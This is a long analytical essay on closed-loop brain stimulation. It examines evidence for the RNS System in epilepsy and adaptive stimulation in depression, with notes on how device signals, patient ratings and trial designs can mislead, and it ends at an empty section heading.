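The idea came from epilepsy surgery. Before operating, doctors stimulate the surface of the brain to find out what each part does, and this sometimes accidentally sets off an afterdischarge, a run of rhythmic activity that resembles a seizure. *Closed-loop Neurostimulation* reports that Lesser and colleagues found they could end an afterdischarge with a second burst of stimulation. The second burst worked best when it was brief, came within 4.5 seconds of the start of the afterdischarge and went to the same spot. In cats, according to *Emerging Trends in Neuromodulation for Treatment of Drug-Resistant Epilepsy*, stimulation in response to epileptic activity stopped it more effectively than continuous stimulation did, and a shorter delay was better.

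Based on these findings, the design objective was to detect a seizure at its source and stop it before it spreads. The findings also gave clinicians a standard for good treatment, which was to place the leads as close to the focus as possible and have the detector catch every seizure as early as it can while ignoring everything else.

An afterdischarge is a convenient stand-in for a seizure because doctors can produce one on demand and know exactly when and where it began. But it began only seconds earlier, in tissue they had just stimulated, whereas a spontaneous seizure may already involve a wide network by the time an electrode picks it up.

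### What the trials found

The main trial before approval enrolled 191 adults with at least three disabling seizures a month (Piper and Tisdall, 2026, *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy*). Everyone received the implant. Four weeks later, the investigators randomly assigned 97 people to have stimulation on and 94 to have it off for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew which. Seizures recorded in the patients' diaries fell by 37.9% with stimulation and by 17.3% without it.

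Kwon, Ripa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation* that the responder rate, the share of patients whose seizures fell by at least half, did not differ between the groups in those 12 weeks. The two results are compatible if stimulation gave many people a modest improvement and few a large one. Surgery alone also seemed to help for a while. *Advances in epilepsy surgery* gives early reductions of 34.2% with stimulation and 25.2% without. The figures for the whole period are further apart, so the gap must have widened as the effect of the operation wore off.

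After the blinded phase, everyone could have stimulation. The median reduction in seizure frequency was 44% after one year, 53% after two and 75% after nine. NeurologyLive's *NeuroPace RNS System Shows Improvements Over 9 Year Period* reports that, of the 256 people in the nine-year study, 28% went at least six months without a seizure at some point and 18% went at least a year. Rao and Rolston count 73% as long-term responders, so more than a quarter went through brain surgery and years of appointments for little benefit.

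None of the later figures has a control group. Piper and Tisdall give three reasons for caution about a similar follow-up of patients with thalamic stimulators that also apply here. Patients who do badly may drop out, doctors may change patients' drugs, and people who have kept a diary for years may tire of it and record fewer seizures. The randomised comparison supports a difference of about 20 percentage points over three months. The rest of the improvement may well be real, but nobody knows how much of it the implant caused.

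### Most stimulation falls between seizures

If the device worked by stopping seizures, it should stimulate about as often as its patients have them. In Pittsburgh it logged an average of 39.5 events an hour, almost all of them presumably detections:

39.5 × 24 × 30 ≈ 28,000 a month

People in the nine-year study had a median of 10 seizures a month before treatment. They are different patients from those whose bursts were counted, and some seizures go unnoticed, but that cannot explain a ratio of nearly 3,000 bursts per seizure. The device delivers most bursts in response to brief abnormal discharges between seizures, or to nothing abnormal at all.

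Each burst also has only a brief direct effect. In *High Frequency Neurostimulation Reduces Interictal Epileptiform Activity Best*, stimulation reduced abnormal spikes mostly in the first 0.4 seconds, and the effect had faded by 0.8 seconds. Even 950 bursts a day would therefore quieten the tissue for a total of less than 13 minutes. The device also usually detects seizures a little late. Sisterson and colleagues compared its detections with the onsets a neurophysiologist marked by eye, and the average detection came before the onset in only 3 of 71 programming periods.

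The most direct test of the design theory is a small 2019 study by Vasileios Kokkinos and colleagues, which Boddeti and colleagues describe. Kokkinos's team searched the stored recordings of 11 patients for two kinds of change. Direct effects, such as seizure activity stopping, appeared within five seconds of a burst of stimulation. Indirect effects appeared at least 27 seconds after one burst and 11 seconds before the next. They included seizures that ended without stimulation, broke into fragments or became shorter.

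Patients with indirect effects were much more likely to report fewer, milder and shorter seizures. The odds ratio for seizure frequency was infinite (p = 0.005). Direct effects were not significantly related to any of these outcomes. Their odds ratios were all below 1, so patients whose seizures visibly stopped after a burst did no better and perhaps slightly worse.

An infinite odds ratio means only that one cell of a two-by-two table was empty, which happens easily with 11 people. The positive half of the result is also close to circular, because a patient whose recorded seizures have become shorter would be expected to report shorter seizures, whatever the cause. The negative half is more informative, because a device that works by stopping seizures should help most where it visibly stops them. However, 11 patients are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

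Rao and Rolston collect several other observations that are hard to reconcile with the design theory. The benefit of RNS builds up over years, whereas a defibrillator works at once. Patients with a seizure focus in each temporal lobe do equally well whether the electrodes are inside or outside the hippocampus. Some people with a large, poorly defined focus do well even though the current reaches only part of it. Long bursts at a low pulse rate can work better than the short, fast bursts chosen to interrupt a seizure.

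Rao and Rolston think that repeated stimulation gradually reorganises the network of connected areas in which seizures arise, so that it starts fewer of them. A stimulator that cannot detect anything provides some support. In the SANTÉ trial, doctors implanted ordinary DBS leads in the anterior nucleus of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the device ran on a timer, one minute on and five minutes off. Piper and Tisdall and Kwon and colleagues report its results, which look remarkably like those of the RNS System:

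| Reduction in seizures | RNS System | Thalamic DBS on a timer |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded phase, stimulation on | 37.9% | 40.4% |
| Blinded phase, stimulation off | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| One year | 44% | 41% |
| Two years | 53% | 56% |
| Latest follow-up | 75% (nine years) | 75% (seven years) |

The table shows that a device can produce this pattern, including the slow improvement, without detecting seizures. The trials had different patients and stimulated different parts of the brain, so comparing them can't rule out a benefit from responding to the signal.

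### Stimulation in low-risk periods

A patient's seizure risk and the amount of abnormal brain activity between seizures rise and fall together in cycles that last a day or several days. *Closed-loop stimulation in periods with less epileptiform activity drives improved epilepsy outcomes* compared how much stimulation patients received in high-risk and low-risk periods. Patients who received more stimulation in low-risk periods had better outcomes. The proposed explanation is that the brain can change its connections more readily when abnormal activity is not disrupting it.

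The word "drives" in the title is stronger than this kind of comparison can support, because nobody assigned patients to receive stimulation at particular times. As a patient gets better for any reason, quiet periods probably become longer, so more of the stimulation falls in them. Still, if the explanation is right, the design has the timing backwards, because a device that responds to epileptic activity stimulates most when there is most of it.

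### Could it still be stopping seizures?

Rao and Rolston allow that very early termination may still contribute, though it would be hard to see in the recordings. If a burst stops a seizure in its first half-second, the recording shows a brief abnormal discharge followed by normal activity, just as it would if the discharge had died out on its own. Only seizures that the device failed to stop in time would grow long enough for a reviewer to recognise, so a study of recorded seizures could miss the ones it stopped early. Some of the 28,000 monthly events may be seizures that never developed.

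Stimulation can certainly end some seizures. *Termination of seizures by ictal transcranial focal cortex stimulation* reports pronounced effects from stimulating the cortex during a seizure, using a different method that delivers the current through the skull.

Even if the device works by stopping seizures, its results might improve slowly over the years simply because clinicians keep adjusting the detectors and raising the charge. This explanation is plausible for the RNS System, but the same paper notes that thalamic and vagus nerve stimulation become more effective over months to years even when the stimulation stays the same.

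To separate the two theories, investigators would have to vary the timing of stimulation and leave the rest alone. One could randomly assign new patients to three groups:

1. The first group has the usual settings.
2. The second group gets the same number of bursts a day, but only when the recording shows no epileptic activity.
3. The third group gets bursts only once a seizure has clearly begun.

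If the benefit comes from stopping established seizures, the third group should do about as well as the first with a tiny fraction of the stimulation. If it comes from lasting changes in the network, the second group should do about as well as the first, and the third should do worse. If the first group did best, a likely reason would be that its stimulation stopped seizures in their first moments. The trial would have to last years, and patients could not switch groups halfway because the effects may persist.

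Rao and Rolston suggest a simpler version, in which clinicians set the detectors to patterns that do not occur at the start of a seizure. They note that the device could then no longer count seizures, so investigators would need diaries or a separate monitor, such as a recorder under the scalp. SMART-DBS, a planned British trial of adaptive stimulation in children, has a single group of about 20 and mainly tests whether the method is feasible, so it will not settle the question.

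### Better detection, worse treatment?

Under the design theory, a clinician who sees a detector responding to harmless activity should make it stricter. If stimulation between seizures does the work, this could be a mistake. Take an invented patient with 6 high-risk hours and 18 low-risk hours a day:

| | Loose detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts per high-risk hour | 100 | 30 |
| Bursts per low-risk hour | 30 | 1 |
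| Bursts per day | 1,140 | 198 |
| Bursts per day in low-risk hours | 540 | 18 |

The strict detector is better by the usual standard because a much larger share of its bursts occurs when a seizure is likely. But it also removes 97% of the stimulation in low-risk hours. Improving the detector with machine learning, as Boddeti and colleagues propose, could remove that stimulation more efficiently.

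Piper and Tisdall write that clinicians now generally set the device to respond to fast activity between seizures, so that it stimulates often and over the long term. The hardware and the control rule haven't changed, but the detector now largely schedules stimulation instead of identifying the event that the device had to stop. A timer might schedule stimulation just as well, and a detector that looks for quiet periods might do it better.

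Looser detection is not automatically safer or more effective either. It triggers more bursts, which drain the battery faster, and a patient who reaches the daily maximum in the afternoon gets no stimulation in the evening. In Pittsburgh this happened on 5.6% of days. Rao and Rolston also cite a study in which changes to stimulation settings that reduced seizures in one risk state worked less well in another. *Interictal short-term high-frequency cortical stimulation modulates epileptogenic zone and distributed network* says it is controversial whether stimulating the focus between seizures can control them at all.

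### Counting seizures with the device that treats them

The RNS System's own counts are an attractive measure of success because it records around the clock, while diaries miss seizures that happen during sleep or without the patient's awareness. But the device counts whatever matches its detectors. If a clinician raises a threshold, the count could fall from 900 to 400 a day without any change in the patient's brain. *Device Recorded Correlates of Clinical Seizure Outcome in Responsive Neurostimulation*, a study of people with a severe childhood-onset epilepsy called Lennox-Gastaut syndrome, therefore compared device counts with diaries only within periods when the settings stayed the same.

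That precaution makes the counts usable over a few months, but it breaks the record at every reprogramming visit, which is when a clinician most wants to know whether the last change helped. It also does nothing about the limited memory. Sisterson and colleagues found several ways in which this distorts the picture:

- The implant can hold only about four 90-second recordings with all four channels, and new ones overwrite old ones. On average, 3% of events left a recording that anyone could look at, and in the typical programming period it was 0.6%.
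- The list of individual events has room for about 700. At 39.5 an hour it fills up in less than 18 hours, and the patients uploaded their data about once a day.
- The hourly counter stops at 255. A patient who went from 260 events an hour to 500 would show no change.

The stored recordings are not a representative sample, because some triggers are more likely than others to save one. When the team corrected for this, the detectors' average sensitivity (the share of probable seizures they caught) rose from 52% to 68%, and their specificity (the share of other activity they correctly ignored) fell from 93% to 85%. A clinician who relied on the stored recordings would have overestimated missed seizures and underestimated false alarms, and might have made the detectors more sensitive for the wrong reason. Overall accuracy ranged from 45% to 100% between programming periods, so the same count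 could reflect very different amounts of seizure activity in two patients, or in one patient a few months apart.

An independent recording does not depend on the device's settings, but its seizure counts can still differ from those in the patient's diary. Piper and Tisdall describe a trial of thalamic DBS in 19 young people with Lennox-Gastaut syndrome. According to the diaries, seizures fell by at least half in 5 of 10 patients with stimulation and 2 of 9 without it, which was not a significant difference. According to 24-hour scalp recordings, they fell by at least half in 8 of 10 with stimulation and none without it. The response rates alone do not show whether the recordings caught seizures that families missed or stimulation suppressed electrical events that made little difference to the patients' lives.

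### A trial in generalised epilepsy

In idiopathic generalised epilepsy, seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start and there is no focus to aim at. NeuroPace's NAUTILUS trial tested the RNS System in 87 people with this condition, using leads in the centromedian nucleus, another part of the thalamus. A month after surgery, the investigators randomly assigned 44 to stimulation and 43 to none. The main outcome, measured from three months after surgery, was the time until the second generalised tonic-clonic seizure, which involves loss of consciousness and convulsions.

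The trial missed its endpoint. According to NeuroPace's *Preliminary Safety and Effectiveness of RNS® System Responsive Thalamic Stimulation* (2025), the median time to a second seizure was 76 days with stimulation and 67 without (p = 0.67). At the median rate before surgery of 1.7 seizures a month, two seizures would take about five weeks, so both groups seem to have improved.

NeuroPace blames the statistical method, which it says could not handle the large differences between patients or effects that change over time. There is some truth to this, since patients had anywhere from 0.5 to 24 of these seizures a month before surgery. Someone at the top of that range would reach the second seizure in about three days, and nothing after that would count towards the main result. An outcome that ends so early suits a device that stops seizures from the day it is switched on, but it is a poor choice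 for one whose benefit grows over years. NeuroPace already had long-term data from its own patients when it planned the trial.

*Responsive Stimulation of the Thalamus for Idiopathic Generalized Epilepsy* (Uysal, Landazuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a second analysis, in which all seizures up to one year fell by 61% in the stimulation group and 49% in the other group (p = 0.030). Patients in the other group could start stimulation after their second seizure, which would have narrowed the gap if stimulation works. But the investigators chose this analysis after the planned one had failed, so the p-value is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen the analysis in advance. By 18 months the median reduction was 77%, again without a control group.

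NeuroPace (2026) announced in July that the FDA had found its application "not approvable in its current form" and wanted more clinical evidence. The company had supplied two-year data during the review at the agency's request. Among participants who had stimulation for 23 of the 24 months and could be evaluated, the median reduction in these seizures was 100%, so at least half had none in the period measured. In August NeuroPace was preparing for another meeting with the agency.

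### Mood and memory

Seizure counts leave out much of what epilepsy does to people, including its effects on memory and mood. So far, the evidence on these effects mainly shows that the implant does no harm. Uysal and colleagues found no adverse effects on cognition, mood or sleep, and NeurologyLive reports that quality-of-life measures, including memory and cognition, did not decline over the nine-year study.

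It is less clear whether stimulation can improve outcomes other than seizure frequency. Abnormal activity between seizures can interfere with normal brain function, so reducing it might help a patient's memory even if the number of seizures stayed the same. A clinician who tuned the device using only its detections and the seizure diary would then see no reason to keep the settings that helped. Piper and Tisdall want future trials to measure mental health and quality of life, and to involve patients in choosing the outcomes. Researchers have also programmed the same implant to treat depression, where there are no seizures to count and the goal is to improve the patient's mood.

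## Depression: a device that responds to a signal of low mood

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes a 36-year-old woman whom a team at UCSF treated with the RNS System. Her severe depression had begun in childhood, and neither several combinations of antidepressants nor electroconvulsive therapy had helped. The implant stimulates her brain for six seconds when it detects a pattern of activity linked to her low moods. Twelve days after treatment began, her depression score had fallen by more than half.

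A neurologist can see stiffness, and a seizure shows up in a brain recording, but the main evidence of low mood is what the person reports. The team used the patient's ratings to find the control signal, choose where to stimulate and judge the result. She improved substantially, but the case cannot show how much of the improvement depended on the device following her mood.

### Why the team personalised the treatment

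Two trials of continuous stimulation for depression had failed to beat sham stimulation. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, a set of slides by Krystal, Chang and colleagues at UCSF, summarises both. In the first, 29 patients had leads in the ventral capsule and ventral striatum (VC/VS), an area deep in the front of the brain that includes part of the reward system. The response rate was 20% with stimulation and 14% with sham. In the second, 90 patients had leads in the subcallosal cingulate, and the rates were 20% and 17%. The investigators stopped that trial halfway because it was very unlikely to succeed.

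Krystal and colleagues point out that each trial stimulated the same target in every patient. Relief also took so long to appear that clinicians could not compare settings. *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Widge, Malone and Dougherty, 2018) similarly argues that the trials did not aim the stimulation at a measurable response in the brain. Dougherty had led the first of the two trials.

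UCSF's method personalises both the location and the timing of stimulation, and the failed trials do not show whether location or timing was the problem. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, report that mapping each patient's nerve fibres before surgery raised the long-term response to cingulate stimulation from about 50% to about 80%. That stimulation was not adaptive, so a better location may be enough for many people, although the patients knew they were receiving treatment.

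The same proceedings include preliminary evidence that the timing of stimulation matters. Stimulation of one depression-related circuit was associated with improvement in people who were severely depressed beforehand, but with new depression in people who were not. So far the evidence only compares different people, but if the same pattern holds within one person as her mood changes, a device should stop stimulating when she feels well.

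### Finding the signal

The search for a signal took ten days in October 2019:

1. Surgeons placed ten temporary electrodes in areas on both sides of the brain that are involved in emotion, including the amygdala, the hippocampus and the VC/VS.
2. The patient completed 335 ratings of depression and anxiety. To make her mood vary, the team had her recall events from her life, watch films and use social media.
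3. A clustering program sorted the ratings into two states, high and low severity. The team tuned it to agree with a six-item version of the Hamilton scale, a standard depression questionnaire.
4. About five times a day she rested for 15 minutes while the electrodes recorded, and then rated her symptoms. The team kept these recordings at least an hour away from any test stimulation and used 35 of them.
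5. For each recording, the team calculated power in six frequency bands at 41 contacts, which gave 246 candidate signals, and looked for those that best separated the two states.

Gamma power in the left and right amygdala was enough to identify the high-severity state with an accuracy of 0.77. Gamma here means fast activity from about 31 to 150 hertz, a much wider range than that of the rhythm in the Parkinson's trials.

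With 246 candidate signals and only 35 recordings, some signals will match the ratings by chance. The team therefore trained its model on 28 recordings and tested it on the other seven, repeating this 1,000 times with different splits. It also ran the model with the mood labels shuffled.

These checks do not rule out a slow drift in the recordings. According to Pharmacy Times' *Study Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms*, the patient's symptoms improved markedly over the ten days. Any signal that changed steadily over the same period, for instance as the tissue recovered from surgery, would also have separated early recordings from late ones. A random split would not reveal this, because it puts recordings from the same day in both the training and test sets.

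The best answer to that worry came after a second operation, in which surgeons implanted the RNS System with one lead in the right amygdala and one in the right VC/VS. In new ten-minute recordings, amygdala gamma accounted for 79% of the variation in the patient's depression ratings and 53% in her anxiety ratings. Drift during the first ten days cannot explain these results, although the new recordings included only 16 ratings.

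### Choosing where and how to stimulate

The team chose the stimulation site by its effect. During the ten days, it tested many sites without telling the patient which was active, and stimulation at one pair of contacts in the right VC/VS improved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials. Single pulses there also produced a stronger response in the amygdala than in the other areas, and scans showed dense nerve fibres connecting the VC/VS to the amygdala.

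A closed loop also needs stimulation to lower the signal that triggers it. Only five trials had enough data to test this. Gamma fell in both trials in which symptoms improved and in none of the other three. If gamma had fallen in two of the five trials at random, they would have been the two with improvement one time in ten. In some of the other three, she had few symptoms to relieve, so those trials were not a fair test of whether gamma can fall without relief.

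For about two and a half months after the second operation, the implant recorded without treating while the team tuned its detector. In the final version, a detection occurred when gamma passed 0.8% of the device's full scale within a two-second window. The number of detections in ten minutes correctly predicted 87% of the time whether the patient was in the high or low state.

The team settled on six-second bursts at 1 milliamp, which helped without her being able to feel them. At 2 milliamps, or with different contacts, she noticed the stimulation, and in some trials it worked less well. The team tested each of those changes only once. They switched on the treatment on day 74.

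### Before and after

| Measure (higher is worse) | Before treatment | During treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery–Åsberg scale (MADRS) | 33 | 14 after 12 days, below 10 some months later |
| Depression marked on a visual scale, weekly average | 77.3 (3 ratings) | 10.5 (31 ratings) |
| Six-item Hamilton scale, weekly average | 16 (2 ratings) | 1.6 (30 ratings) |

A MADRS score below 10 counts as remission. Scangos and colleagues note that only about 3.5% of people with depression this resistant reach remission within a year of usual treatment, so the patient is unlikely to have recovered so fast by coincidence.

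Still, the weekly averages before treatment rest on two or three ratings. The patient did not know the location or settings of the stimulation, but the clinicians sometimes did, and there was no control condition. She had also gone into remission once before, for six weeks after the ten days of mapping, when she had no implant. The test stimulation, or the hope and attention that came with the study, may have caused that remission. Either could also have contributed to the second improvement, which makes it harder to attribute that improvement to triggering the stimulation in response to the signal. Scangos and colleagues say that the study could not establish whether the treatment works.

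### The daily cap

Over two months the device averaged 468 detections a day, mostly in the daytime. The team allowed it 300 bursts:

300 × 6 seconds = 1,800 seconds = 30 minutes of stimulation

468 − 300 = 168 detections without a burst

168 ÷ 468 = 36%

On an average day, more than a third of detections therefore triggered no stimulation. The share over the whole period must have been higher, because unused bursts from a quiet day did not carry over to a busy one. The device reached its limit on 81.1% of days, on average at 19:40, and the count did not reset until 7:00 the next morning.

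The team set the cap because evening stimulation disturbed the patient's sleep. Amygdala gamma contains no information about whether a burst of stimulation will keep her awake later that night. The six Hamilton items that the team used to choose the signal covered sadness, guilt, apathy, fatigue, anxiety and energy, but not sleep. Someone therefore had to notice the sleep problem separately and add a rule for it.

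A daily cap on bursts is an awkward way to protect sleep, because the device reaches it soonest on the days with the most detections. Suppose the cap is 300 bursts and detections come evenly between 7:00 and 23:00. On a day with 400 detections, the device delivers its last burst at 19:00. On a day with 600, it does so at 15:00, and the patient gets no stimulation for the rest of what may be her worst day of the week. On a day with 290, the device can keep stimulating until bedtime, which the cap was supposed to prevent.

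A fixed stopping time would serve the purpose better. Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, list programmable start and stop times among the features that future psychiatric implants need. No company sells an FDA-approved implant designed for adaptive psychiatric treatment, so researchers use devices made for epilepsy or movement disorders. Some of these cannot adjust their clocks for a new time zone, so a reset set for 7:00 in San Francisco would happen at 10:00 in New York.

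The patient did well even though the device did not stimulate after every detection. Perhaps half an hour of stimulation a day is enough because the benefit outlasts each burst. According to Pharmacy Times, the good effects lasted for hours during the mapping. If the benefit does last, the device may not need to respond to each dip in mood, and bursts on a timer might work as well, as they might in epilepsy.

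### The same ratings at both ends

Checking a brain signal against a person's mood ratings is reasonable, since nobody has a better measure of mood. The UCSF team did it first with stimulation off. The check becomes circular once the device is running, because stimulation can change the signal and the ratings separately:

signal = activity related to mood + direct effect of stimulation on the amygdala

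rating = mood + effect of stimulation or expectation on the answer

In an invented example, a patient's depression, her rating and her gamma all start at 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. Stimulation lowers gamma by 40 because the two areas are connected, and her rating drops by 40 because she feels briefly energised or expects to feel better. Her depression is still at 70, but the treatment looks like a success because both measures have fallen to 30 and agree as well as before.

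Because of the device's design, stimulation probably affects the signal directly. The team needed a stimulation site that strongly influences the amygdala for the closed loop to work, but this means stimulation could reduce gamma activity without relieving depression. The patient also preferred the contacts where stimulation felt pleasurable and energising, and a pleasant feeling can improve a rating even if the depression has not improved.

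Two facts count against the view that her improvement came from a passing sensation or from expectation. The bursts in daily use were too weak for her to feel, and her depression scores stayed low for months, which a passing sensation would not explain. Expectation could last longer, but it would have to relieve an illness that had persisted through many earlier treatments, which had also raised her hopes.

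Scangos and colleagues also compared daily depression ratings with daily detections over two months and found a strong association (p = 0.00028). Their method can match a bad day to a high count up to three days away, and it compares the resulting fit with the fits from 10,000 shuffled versions of the counts. Shuffling removes gradual trends as well as any real link, so two unrelated series that both drift slowly could fit each other better than the shuffled versions do. The result therefore supports the signal less firmly than the p-value suggests.

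The device still reached its cap on most days, making at least 300 detections, although the patient's ratings had fallen to a fraction of their earlier level. Each burst of stimulation may have cut short a dip in mood before she noticed it, or many of the detections may have had little to do with depression. Telling these explanations apart would require at least the number of detections per day before treatment, which the published account does not give separately.

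*Biomarkers*, a review of signals for psychiatric stimulation, lists three requirements for closed-loop use: high specificity, a high signal-to-noise ratio and fine temporal resolution. A signal could meet all three and still stop tracking mood once stimulation starts.

### Telling relief from suppression

One fairly easy test would be to question the patient at random moments during treatment, as the Berlin team did by phone, and compare her answers with the detections just before. If she often feels low while gamma is quiet, or feels fine during a run of detections, the signal no longer tracks her mood. She would have to answer without knowing what the device had just done, which is possible because she can't feel the bursts.

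A harder test would be to lower gamma to the same degree by stimulating a different site or using different settings. If gamma is part of what causes her depression, her mood should improve again. If it does not, lower gamma was a side effect of treatment that worked in some other way. The treatment could still be good, but the device would be using the wrong signal to decide when to give it.

Measures that do not depend on the patient's description of her mood would also help, such as sleep, a return to work, or the judgement of relatives who do not know whether stimulation is on. *Affective bias predicts changes in depression during deep brain stimulation therapy* used a behavioural task alongside the usual scales in people with DBS for depression, including eight at Emory University. Stimulation could also directly alter performance on a task, but it is less likely to distort task performance,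 a sleep record and a relative's judgement all in the same way.

### The PReSiDio trial

The patient took part in a larger UCSF study, PReSiDio, which plans to enrol 12 people. Each goes through the ten days of mapping and receives an RNS implant if the team finds an effective site. The team then spends roughly 4 to 12 months finding a signal and adjusting the device. Participants must have mood ratings that vary by at least two points over three days, because the team can't find a signal of changing mood in someone whose mood does not change. The results will therefore provide little evidence about people with steady depression.

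The last stage is a blinded crossover. Each person receives three conditions in random order, for six weeks each, and later repeats them. Lampert and colleagues describe the conditions as stimulation triggered by the patient's own signal, intermittent stimulation on a fixed schedule, and sham. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression (PReSiDio)*, a copy of the registry entry, instead describes the second as stimulation triggered by a "sham biomarker".

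A fixed schedule is unrelated to mood but also regular, and the brain might respond differently to regular bursts. A sham trigger could keep the bursts irregular, so that only their link to mood changed. As with replaying a beta controller's changes at unrelated times, the comparison with triggered stimulation is fair only if both conditions deliver the same number of bursts.

According to a registry copy on Syfrah, the trial's primary outcome is the difference in MADRS scores between active and sham stimulation, not between triggered and untriggered bursts, and completion is expected in June 2030. Twelve people may be enough to show a large benefit over sham, but a modest advantage of triggered bursts would be easy to miss.

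Lasting effects could also hide a benefit. The 2021 patient stayed in remission for six weeks after the mapping, the length of one condition. A patient like her could switch from active stimulation to sham and remain well until the next switch, making the sham look effective. Randomizing the order spreads this problem across the conditions but does not remove it.

The results so far come from the earlier stages. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports on the first four participants. Stimulation of at least one site repeatedly produced immediate relief, and triggered stimulation could sustain an antidepressant effect. Later slides by Krystal and colleagues list six participants and call the evidence preliminary. Lampert and colleagues still described the trial as ongoing in December 2025, and none of these accounts gives results from the blinded stage. UCSF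 also plans to test the method in bipolar depression, according to its trial page, *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*.

The wider evidence is just as limited. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a review of work published up to 2024, found five studies of closed-loop stimulation, none with more than five participants. In November 2026, a team at Zhejiang University in China announced that five of six patients had reached remission with its closed-loop system, DeepAxtiv, and that the effects appeared within one to eight weeks. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) notes that the study had no control group and that the team had not published a paper.

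### Signals for the clinician to read

The UCSF team had its patient watch films and recall events from her life to get enough variation in her mood. The signal the team found may therefore respond to ordinary sadness as well as to illness. At a funeral, the device could detect the signal many times and stimulate each time, although most people would think her grief appropriate.

Other groups have looked for signals that change over weeks and that a clinician reads before deciding whether to adjust the treatment. *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan et al., 2023) proposes one from the subcallosal cingulate, the target in the 90-person trial. It is meant to show whether a patient is recovering rather than her mood at a given moment. It could help a clinician judge whether two weeks of low mood are the start of a relapse, which calls for more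 stimulation, or a reaction to losing a job, which may not.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain actions. *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* (Provenza et al., 2024) reports that activity in the ventral striatum follows a regular daily cycle, which became less regular in patients who responded to treatment. One possible reason is that patients who no longer spend their days on the same rituals have more varied days. The change would then be a result of recovery, not its cause.

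It takes days of recording to establish that a daily cycle has become irregular, so this signal could not trigger six-second bursts of stimulation. It would also be a poor target for an automatic controller. A device rewarded for irregular activity could probably produce it by stimulating at random times, without easing the patient's compulsions. A clinician who saw the same change in the recording would still ask whether the patient was washing her hands for three hours a day.

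These slower signals depend on ratings too, since researchers choose them by comparing recordings with clinical scales. But a wrong reading does not change the current until someone has seen the patient. The disadvantage is that a person who becomes suicidal between appointments gets no help from a signal that nobody checks until the following month.

It remains unclear how much signals need to differ between patients. Fleeting and colleagues report that in a trial in Shanghai, slow theta rhythms in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small structure connected to the amygdala, predicted how 26 people with depression would respond to stimulation up to a year later. HealthDay's *Deep Brain Stimulation Yields Improvements in Refractory Depression* (2025) reports that 50% of patients responded and 35% reached remission in the unblinded phase. Theta power also tracked momentary anxiety,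 so even a signal that many patients share may not be specific to depression.

In an OCD trial that uses temporary electrodes much as UCSF did, Fleeting and colleagues report that the best signals differed among the first four participants, but some features recurred, such as fast activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. With shared signals, future patients would not need the ten days of mapping or one of the two operations, and researchers could test the signals in larger groups.

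Fitoz and colleagues (2026) report in a preprint that common signals recorded at home track recovery from depression during DBS. But home recordings are less detailed than hospital recordings. The Percept stores its snapshots of brain activity as rounded values, and *Subspace Learning with Interval-Censored Likelihoods for Dequantizing Percept PC LFP Snapshots* (2026) develops a statistical method for recovering some of the detail lost to rounding.

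## When feeling better and getting better come apart

A patient's mood and symptoms usually improve together, but clinicians have described people in whom stimulation helped one and left the other unchanged or made it worse. All of them had continuous stimulation, and a doctor or the patient set its strength by hand. These cases still matter for adaptive stimulation because a controller aimed at mood or a symptom score would need a rule for handling them.

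### Happy, with the same compulsions

*Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) discusses a young woman with OCD whom the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys treated. Surgery had not eased her compulsions, but at one group of settings she suddenly felt very happy. She asked Denys to leave the settings alone because she finally felt well. He replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, "not to make you happy", and turned the device off.

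Denys told this story to a Dutch newspaper in 2007 and gave no symptom scores or dates. He said only that the compulsions had not diminished right after the procedure, so they might have eased later at the same setting. His team had also not yet found settings that relieved the compulsions, so the patient may have been choosing between a pleasant setting and a continued search for one that treated the illness.

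Her happiness could even have been a good sign. According to *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, a smile or a lift in mood during programming might help identify the electrode contacts that will work best, though nobody knows how well it predicts later benefit. A clinician who chooses contacts based on these reactions is using happiness as a proxy for symptom relief.

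### A request to be a little happier

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes the second patient, a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety whose symptoms had improved. He had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When the stimulator's battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety at each, on a scale from 1 to 10.

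| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. A controller set to minimise anxiety would have selected 4 volts, and one set to maximise well-being would have selected 4 or possibly 5. A controller that combined the two scores would not have selected 3 either. It would have needed a target to stop at, and someone would have had to decide what was normal for a man who had been ill for years.

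Synofzik and the patient also wanted to save battery power. Because energy use rises with the square of the voltage, 4 volts would have used about 1.8 times as much energy as 3 volts (16 ÷ 9). The ratings also came from a single session, which could not show how the patient would feel after a month at 4 volts.

The next day the man felt fine but asked for a higher setting, because he thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that mood should have room to move in both directions so that good events can still feel good. The man gave in but later stopped coming to his check-ups.

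### Mobile and manic, or lucid and bedridden

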